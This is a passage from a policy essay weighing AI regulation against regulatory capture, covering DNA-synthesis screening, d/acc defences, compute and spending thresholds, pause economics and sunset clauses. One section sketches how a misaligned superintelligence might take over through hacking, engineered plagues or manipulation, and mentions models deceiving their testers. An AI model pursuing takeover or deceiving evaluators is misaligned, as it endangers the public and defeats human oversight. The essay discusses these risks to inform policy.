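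The thresholds may change. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, though only the legislature can adopt them, and the law's opening findings say that smaller developers may need "additional legislation" in future. The duties are already growing. Illinois added audits, and New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

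Supporters intended some of this growth. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted, and Ball himself later proposed audits. A sceptic who would accept only disclosure should therefore expect pressure for stronger rules whenever the documents reveal something frightening. New York's broad grant of power deserves more suspicion than Illinois's audits, which legislators openly voted for, because it lets the New York office add duties that no legislator has voted on.

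## How to spend on defences against AI misuse

Liability, insurance, audits and disclosure are meant to change how AI developers behave. Governments, charities and companies can also make the world harder to attack by paying people to repair software, check orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and work out how to align AI. Most of these defences also work against criminals who use a foreign or downloaded model, which American rules for developers can't easily reach.

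### Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the best-known version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks some technologies mostly help attackers and others mostly help defenders, and he wants society to speed up the defensive ones. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and the *d* also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. His examples of defensive technologies include sturdier infrastructure, faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure computers and tools that help people recognise scams.

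Buterin argues that strong defences also protect political freedom. Switzerland can leave most power with its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Likewise, a country that can produce a vaccine within a month has less need to order people to stay at home. But he doesn't expect the profit motive to supply enough defence. He tells libertarians that d/acc accepts some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

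People in AI safety replied that this might work over 50 years, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this reply the most compelling argument against his essay, and explained which restrictions he would support if AI risk was high and time was short.

He would start with liability. He prefers to hold users responsible, because they decide what an AI system does, but would include the companies that build or supply it, since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. He also suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do great harm. This would give every business a reason to buy better security, though a hospital could have to pay for an attack that had also crippled it.

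If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Chips in AI data centres would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover all the chips or none, so lobbyists would have no exemptions to ask for and governments couldn't easily exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. But any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a sceptic would expect such bodies to be captured.

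Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the pause is worthwhile only if people use it to build defences.

Ball arrived at a similar list by asking what only government can coordinate. In the June 2026 essay on Hyperdimensional that called for private auditors, he argued that these auditors would free officials to help repair software, especially in critical infrastructure. He expected biosecurity to need an even broader effort, with compulsory screening of DNA orders and much better monitoring for outbreaks. Safeguards inside AI models would help too, but few biological design tools, the specialised AI systems that design genetic sequences and proteins, have them. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 percent of these tools had such safeguards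 in 2025.

### Choosing what to fund

A defence is more useful if it covers several threats and works no matter who the attacker is. Clean indoor air slows a natural flu as well as an engineered one, and repairing a software flaw keeps out both criminals and foreign spies. Public money also achieves more when it funds defences that nobody else would pay for. If Microsoft would repair a flaw in its own product at its own expense, public money for that repair adds nothing. Insurers may also pay for some prevention, but only against losses they cover.

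| Defence | Main threat | Does it work without knowing the attacker? | Who would pay without government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Cyberattacks | Yes | Companies, for their own products, but few people for free software that everyone uses |
| DNA screening | Engineered pathogens | Partly, because it checks the order as well as the customer | Sellers that want a good reputation |
| Outbreak detection | Natural and engineered disease | Yes | Almost nobody |
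| Alignment research | Misaligned AI | Yes, if developers use the results | Developers, where it improves their products |

Cost is harder to judge. If a defence costs *C* a year and lowers the annual chance of a disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would do damage *L*, then the risk it removes per dollar is

Δ*p* × *L* ÷ *C*

In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposed that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on metagenomic surveillance. Metagenomic surveillance reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so that officials can notice a virus nobody was looking for. If a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, the system would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance of one by 0.001 percentage points.

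Nearly any pandemic project could claim to clear that very low bar, so officials need to compare projects with one another. For surveillance, RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* concluded that decision-makers lack evidence on what systems cost and how well they perform. Costs also vary greatly by virus. Early estimates for sewage monitoring put the average yearly cost of detection at 1 percent incidence at about $19,000 for a virus like norovirus and $2.9 million for one like the virus that causes Covid.

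### DNA screening as a worked case

Anyone can download the genomes of many dangerous viruses, but as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out, building a virus also takes physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a good reason for ordering. Many do this voluntarily, but *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 percent of orders still go unscreened.

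RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared three policies over ten years. It estimated annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition attached to EU research funding and €4.6 billion for a legal requirement. The legal requirement would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 it cost, which implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year and benefits of €5.5 billion. It would still break even if RAND had overstated the benefits almost sixfold.

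A legal requirement does so much better because an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't screen. Suppose screening catches 95 percent of the dangerous orders it examines, and an attacker places five orders at random. If sellers screen 80 percent of orders, each attempt has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is 25 percent. That chance rises to 46 percent at 90 percent coverage and 77 percent at full coverage. An attacker who knows which sellers don't screen will buy from one of them.

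The 95 percent figure may be far too high. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. A mandate would accomplish little unless somebody kept testing providers with mock orders.

Screening itself is fairly cheap. RAND assumed that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, though some companies say they spend $20. BioBricks (2026) found a median advertised price of $0.11 per base pair, the unit of DNA length, so a gene of 1,500 base pairs costs about $165. If sellers flag one order in 50, a €100 check adds an average of €2 per order. RAND's estimate of the total cost is much higher because it also includes the value of legitimate research that screening delays, prevents or drives abroad.

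These estimates come mostly from people who already care about biosecurity. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for RAND's study, although RAND says donors don't influence its findings. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, calculated a benefit to Britain of £3.50 per £1 spent, and it sits on a government advisory panel on engineering biology, according to Vallance (2026) in *Genetics*. Both estimates depend on guesses about how often rare attacks will happen.

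Hovde and colleagues, who work for a group that favours AI safeguards and for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, did not think a screening mandate would help big DNA companies shut out small ones. Free screening software exists, about four companies compete fiercely for bulk orders, and dozens of smaller ones sell specialised products for which screening is a small part of the cost. Providers told them that the biggest expense was uncertainty about how much screening was enough, which a clear rule would reduce.

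This is persuasive about small American companies. But Hovde and colleagues also promote the mandate as a way to help American companies against cheaper Chinese ones. Only one of those Chinese companies had declared that it followed the US government's voluntary standard. The firms that sell screening services would also gain customers. Some Chinese sellers may be unsafe, but a sceptic should check that the rule lets in any foreign seller that passes the tests.

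### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, but people still have to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger showed repairs for about 4 percent of these flaws.

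Criminals exploit only a small share of known flaws, so most of the 4,866 in the backlog will probably never be used in an attack. But the backlog suggests that another dollar would do more good spent on repairs than on more searching. When Anthropic began the programme in April 2026, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for AI-written repairs as well as searches, but not for volunteer maintainers' living costs.

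AI may eventually shrink the backlog. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Maintainers have a harder job, because they must also decide whether to trust a repair from a stranger's AI system.

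### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

Other announced sums varied enormously, and some were pledges that the funder had yet to spend:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged in October 2025 | Curing disease and making society resilient to AI |
| British government | £1 billion in June 2025 | A centre for research on animal diseases |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million offered in February 2025 | Technical AI safety research |
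| Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute | £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Alignment research |
| OpenAI | $10 million in credits in February 2026 | Cyber defence |
| DARPA | $8.5 million in prizes in August 2025 | AI that repairs software |

Meanwhile the American government moved to cut spending on some defences. In August 2025 the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly to a new virus. The White House also proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's 2026 budget by $491 million.

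Alignment research received little public money by comparison. Developers already pay for research that makes their products follow instructions, and subsidising it may just help them sell more powerful models sooner. Public money adds more when it funds research that would help every developer and give none an advantage, such as work on better ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers.

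### Public choice and defence budgets

Defence against a pandemic is a public good, since it protects people whether or not they paid for it. This is the standard argument for funding it through taxes, but politicians have little incentive to spend the money well. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. A politician who prevents a pandemic has no visible result to show voters. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* warns that "the absence of crisis must not lead to complacency".

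DNA screening has followed the same pattern. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice to a series of reactions by government and companies after scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

When governments do fund defences, contractors compete for the money. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that, for most of the 2010s, the United States spent nearly half of its emergency medical stockpile budget, about $500 million a year, on anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. When Covid came, the stockpile was short of masks. This fits Mancur Olson's logic well, because Emergent had a great deal to gain from each contract and no organised group represented the people who would later need masks.

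Agencies also have an interest in their own budgets. UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, calculated that it returns £7.20 for every £1 spent on it. That estimate may be right, but few agencies would publish an unfavourable one.

Buterin takes these problems seriously and has experimented with ways to fund public goods without officials choosing the projects. Under quadratic funding, a matching fund adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project, squares the total and tops the project up to that amount. If 100 people give $1 each, their project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, the project gets (√100)² = $100. Buterin concedes that the scheme becomes a popularity contest. Projects that people see every day do well, while the obscure software they depend on, which is often most in need of repair, gets nothing.

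Under his latest idea, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other comparisons. Jurors can answer these narrow questions more reliably than they can say what a project is worth to humanity. Each juror sees only a few, chosen at random, which gives them less opportunity to do favours.

A captured defence budget usually does less harm than a captured regulator, because it wastes money but doesn't forbid anything. Research is the exception, because scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. Buterin notes that government-funded work of this kind may have caused the Covid pandemic. A defensive project can therefore have a negative *r*, like the regulation that Tabarrok fears.

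### Misaligned superintelligence

Safety advocates mostly welcome these defences, but doubt that they would hold against a superintelligence acting on its own. Buterin matches each way an AI might take over with a defence: secure computers against hacking, biosecurity against a released plague, and info-defence against manipulation. But this covers only the methods that people have thought of. Even if there were just ten methods, and defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of blocking each one, they would have only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of blocking them all.

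Defenders would also rely on AI to patch software and watch for outbreaks. If those systems were misaligned too, the defences could fail together. Buterin's historical examples, such as smog and the ozone layer, are problems people lived with for decades while they worked on a solution, but with a superintelligence they might not get a second attempt.

Buterin shares much of this worry. In *My techno-optimism* he doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because the strongest might improve itself and gain a permanent lead. He hopes that people will eventually merge with AI through brain implants, but that would not help if superintelligence arrives first. Hardening the world therefore suits someone like Ball, who worries mainly about misuse, much better than someone who expects AI itself to attack.

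### Defences that are also rules

The other reply is that some of these defences are themselves regulation, such as requiring DNA companies to screen their customers, keep records and pass official tests. Yet this rule has support from people who oppose most others. In June 2026 the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball used to work, organised an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. Its supporters ranged from heads of the major AI labs to safety groups and AI sceptics, according to HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The records would let investigators trace an attack to its source, even if no single order had looked suspicious.

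A sceptic can consistently support screening, because it requires officials to judge a list of sequences and does not regulate AI models. Screening would still need competent enforcement across a scattered industry. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, reported that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Someone who rejects a mandate could instead support making screening a condition of public research funding, but RAND estimates that this would lose about three-quarters of the net benefit.

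## How to write rules that a weak regulator can still enforce

Some sceptics support DNA screening because officials only have to check that companies compare orders with a list. Safety advocates can ask for AI rules that are similarly easy to check, which would still work if the regulator were short of staff, under pressure from lobbyists and sometimes wrong.

Few advocates of AI regulation had published anything by 2024 on how regulatory capture could make AI more dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's post, Richard Ngo said he had seen hardly any such writing. A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that nearly everyone they talked to in AI policy had thought about the problem, and Ngo answered that he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts. Lawyers and policy analysts have since worked out several designs for rules that a weak regulator can still enforce.

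### Narrow powers and bright lines

A narrow mandate lists what an agency may do, which leaves interest groups fewer powers to redirect. By contrast, HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) pointed out that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. No agency could read all those assessments, so officials would have had to choose whom to pursue.

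A narrow mandate fails when the danger falls outside it, as the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's reporting law. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving an agency few powers but letting it use them on many subjects. For example, an agency that can only demand documents does limited damage even if it asks about the wrong things.

Bright-line rules replace a judgement with a measurement. An official who must decide whether a model is "unreasonably dangerous" has to rely on the developer's expertise, but anyone can see whether a number is above a published limit. The developer can check whether it complies before it acts, and a court can easily correct a mistake. But companies will design their products to stay just inside the line, and new technology may make the line irrelevant. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives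 the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The usual bright line in AI law is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, often 10²⁶ operations. Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that this threshold quickly becomes outdated. Supporters of SB 1047 chose it in 2024 to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Soon after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

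A model like o1 also performs better when it uses more computation to answer a question. The threshold doesn't count that computation because it happens after training. Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper, which brings more ordinary models above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

A threshold based on what each model cost to train has similar problems. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

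Even measuring the computation is hard. It's unclear whether to count the operations lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or those another model used to produce the training data. Developers will prefer whichever answer keeps them below the threshold, and officials would have to audit their training records to catch any undercounting.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to do so this year. Officials without technical expertise can track a company's spending more easily than how it trains its models, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models. American law often regulates banks and insurers at the company level too, because their products change constantly and one bad internal process can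 suddenly make a safe product risky.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. Nobody has to define a "new model" either, because the company reports at regular intervals on whatever dangerous abilities it has found, and between reports if it makes a major decision.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected companies as one, and only five to ten American companies are near the frontier. A high threshold also spares small firms and lets a weak agency concentrate on a few large ones, but it fails if small firms can build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this,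 though they suggest heavy spending on defences.

The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, but it covers only developers that both spend heavily and have at least $50 million in revenue. A lab that spent $5 billion on AI for its own use and sold nothing would be exempt, even though its systems might be the hardest for outsiders to monitor. A test based on spending alone would cover it.

Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, because Congress is too slow. They concede that this gives unelected officials more control over an important technology. The choice depends on whether one expects more harm from an outdated definition or from officials who can change it. A definition based on annual spending is a good compromise for a sceptic, since it should need fewer updates.

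### Rules that wait for evidence

Under an if-then rule, a duty begins only when something specific happens. For example, a developer might have to protect a model against theft by foreign governments once tests show that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. This avoids imposing duties for dangers that never appear. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every developer that spends heavily to run the tests, and using the results only to decide which further duties apply.

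LawAI (2026) published a proposal by two researchers who mostly disagree about how much to regulate AI. They would pass a law now but delay its effect until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. For example, a ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities would take effect once the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could recognise such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. A small firm could afford that, and AI able to do the job would probably be advanced enough to justify the rule.

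The researchers admit that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding. Legislators could set a deadline for it or let a court make it. A 1 percent error rate may also leave a weak agency with too much work. If one model in 1,000 has the risky abilities, then among 100,000 models the system would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also 999 harmless ones. People would still have to review more than a thousand cases, about nine-tenths of them false alarms.

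### A pause as a simple rule

Kokotajlo thought a general pause on building the most advanced AI would be "harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced". The commenter who answered John Cochrane favoured a pause because it demands less technical competence. Officials wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe. Inspectors could check whether the largest data centres were idle, and any company that wanted an exemption would have to ask for it openly.

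Even so, Kokotajlo expected companies to be powerful enough to prevent a pause, and he thought some more complicated proposals were better. Another commenter, Rudi C, feared a "selective pause" that stopped open research while governments and big companies carried on. Kokotajlo replied that most supporters wanted above all to stop the big labs. But he agreed that the mix of tests and safeguards then under discussion could easily spare those labs, and said he had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this.

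A pause also needs a definition of what must stop, which again raises the problem of measuring computation. AI will keep advancing if developers may still improve existing models or search for better algorithms, but banning that work would require inspectors to watch researchers as well as data centres.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared three kinds of pause:

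| Kind of pause | How it ends | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer delays its own release | A competitor catches up | Leads last only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Officials lift it | It may exempt the armed forces, and work may move abroad |
| Countries agree on a ban | The countries agree to lift it | It needs worldwide enforcement and may become permanent |

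An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it. Removing the exemption would mean inspecting governments, and an authority strong enough to do that would revive the fear of totalitarianism.

Bostrom also explained how a short pause could last indefinitely without anyone planning it. A swimmer who dreads cold water decides to go in a minute later, then makes the same decision again. Officials who are neither old nor ill might likewise always prefer to wait a little longer, and by the time they are old, younger officials will have replaced them. Competition would normally end the delay, but a worldwide ban removes the competition.

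### What a year's delay costs

If advanced AI would soon end most deaths, even a well-run pause would let people die who could have been saved. To justify a one-year pause, Matthew Barnett required it to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, matching the share of people who die each year. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent would need the pause to bring it below 9.3 percent, a relative cut of 7 percent.

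The exact figure is slightly lower, because some people who die during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, *p* the chance of catastrophe without a pause and Δ the reduction that the pause brings. More people survive with the pause if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + Δ) > 1 − *p*

At *p* = 10 percent, Δ has to be above 0.63 points. At 80 percent, it only has to be above 0.14.

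Kokotajlo accepted Barnett's threshold of 0.7 percent for people who care mainly about those alive today. He guessed that a one-year pause just as developers reached human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett replied that he put the risk at not much above 10 percent, so hardly any policy could cut it by ten points. He thought a pause could plausibly meet the 0.7 percent threshold, but doubted people's explanations of how it would help.

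Their guesses lead to very different advice about longer pauses. At this rate, 6.8 percent of people alive today would die within ten years, 6.1 points more than within one year. A ten-year pause is still worthwhile if the first year reduces the risk by ten points and the next nine reduce it by another ten. If each of those reductions is only one point, the pause should end after a year.

The calculation assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths soon after it arrived. If AI ended only half, the required reduction would halve. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, that the pause would delay AI by exactly a year, and that *p* is the risk if somebody builds advanced AI. It counts each death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. Equal counting makes most sense if AI would give them centuries of healthy life.

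Bostrom's paper has a fuller model for people alive today, in which safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. In its simplest version with a choice of timing, people should wait until the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before advanced AI, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *r* is how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, because the average person has about 40 years left, and *m*₁ at about 0.07 percent, for an average lifespan of 1,400 years. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. Someone who starts at 10 percent shouldn't wait at all.

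But 2.5 percent is more than three times the share of people who now die each year. With Barnett's 0.7 percent, the threshold is 5.6 percent, and the risk takes about five and a half years to fall from 10 percent to that level. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would die faster as it aged. Still, the case for launching immediately at a 10 percent risk depends heavily on this simplification.

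Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In these models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, which is also when Kokotajlo wanted a pause.

If we count future people, a much smaller cut in AI risk can justify a pause. Suppose 1,000 future people will live for each person alive today, but only if humanity survives. A year's deaths are then about 0.0007 percent of the lives at stake, so a year's pause needs to cut the risk by only about that much. But other causes of extinction now matter more than ordinary deaths. If advanced AI would have removed a 0.01 percent yearly chance of extinction from another cause, a year's pause has to cut AI risk by at least 0.01 percentage points.

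In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the calculation as an argument for speed, despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a view that counts only existing people, but he thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

### Do expiry dates work?

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Such a clause could keep a pause from lasting indefinitely and force Congress to reconsider an agency that interest groups had captured. According to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), legislatures have often attached sunset clauses to counter-terrorism powers and Covid restrictions.

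American states have tried expiry dates, starting with Colorado in 1976. Eventually 35 states passed laws that made agencies expire, typically after four to twelve years, unless legislators renewed them. Some states later repealed these laws, and few agencies closed, according to Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision*. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that states' income per person was on average 27 percent higher within ten years of adopting such a law. That estimate is implausibly large for a law about reviewing agencies, and it shrinks when the researchers compare only well-matched states. The paper also finds that the gains fade after about five years, which is easier to believe because agencies learn how to survive a review.

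In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov studied did expire (*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, 2017). But he didn't find the link between temporary laws and better regulation that many scholars expect.

A recent American case is Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad. It was due to expire in April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded both failed in the House. Congress passed two short extensions, the second by a House vote of 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026), before the law lapsed in June.

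The expiry date gave critics bargaining power, but it didn't stop the surveillance. A court authorises collection for a year at a time, and each authorisation remains valid even if the law lapses (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March, so collection could continue for about nine more months (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*). An AI law would need to specify whether orders and licences end when the law does.

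Suppose Congress has a 5 percent chance each year of repealing a bad law, so the law lasts 20 years on average. Making it expire every five years unless renewed would cut that to about seven years if Congress renewed it half the time, but only to about 15 if Congress renewed it nine times out of ten. A good law would lose just as many years if Congress were equally likely to let it lapse.

Earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that bills with expiry dates are more likely to pass, which helps bad bills as well as good ones. Renewals also give lobbyists regular chances to demand changes. If the law restrains a rich industry, the industry can end it by blocking one renewal vote.

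### Two mistakes that are hard to undo

Someone who fears both AI and regulators wants to avoid an irreversible catastrophe and also bad regulation that is never repealed. Bad regulation can at least end, as control of airline routes did. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to persist, and note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Preemption of state laws could be just as hard to reverse, so Winter and Bullock would override state AI rules only after Congress has decided what should replace them.

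The strategy of "radical optionality" avoids heavy rules for now while preparing government to act well if it has to. It would require companies to report to officials, expand the federal testing centre, protect whistleblowers and help developers guard their models from theft. It would also create a "reserve corps" of private experts whom government could call on in an emergency. Most of this would place little burden on companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

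Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on such preparations. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history justifies the cost. But almost any project could meet that standard, as with pandemic defences, so officials would still have to compare projects.

Preparation helps only if officials act in time. If a catastrophe comes without warning, a country that prepared measures but waited to use them will have used none. If-then rules reduce this danger because legislators agree in advance on what will happen when a condition is met, though somebody still has to notice that it has been met.

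Sceptics may worry more that a capable agency will look for reasons to use its power. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. This oversight is a weak safeguard when the pressure comes from the White House, as it did in Anthropic's case. Because of the danger of abuse, they don't propose wider emergency powers. They also suggest that government should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

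Congress could go further by separating the testing of models from the power to block them. It could fund a permanent testing centre without that power, much like Britain's. A separate law could set out when officials may stop a release, with a published threshold, a right of appeal to a court and an expiry date. If Congress let that law lapse, the testing centre would still have its experts.
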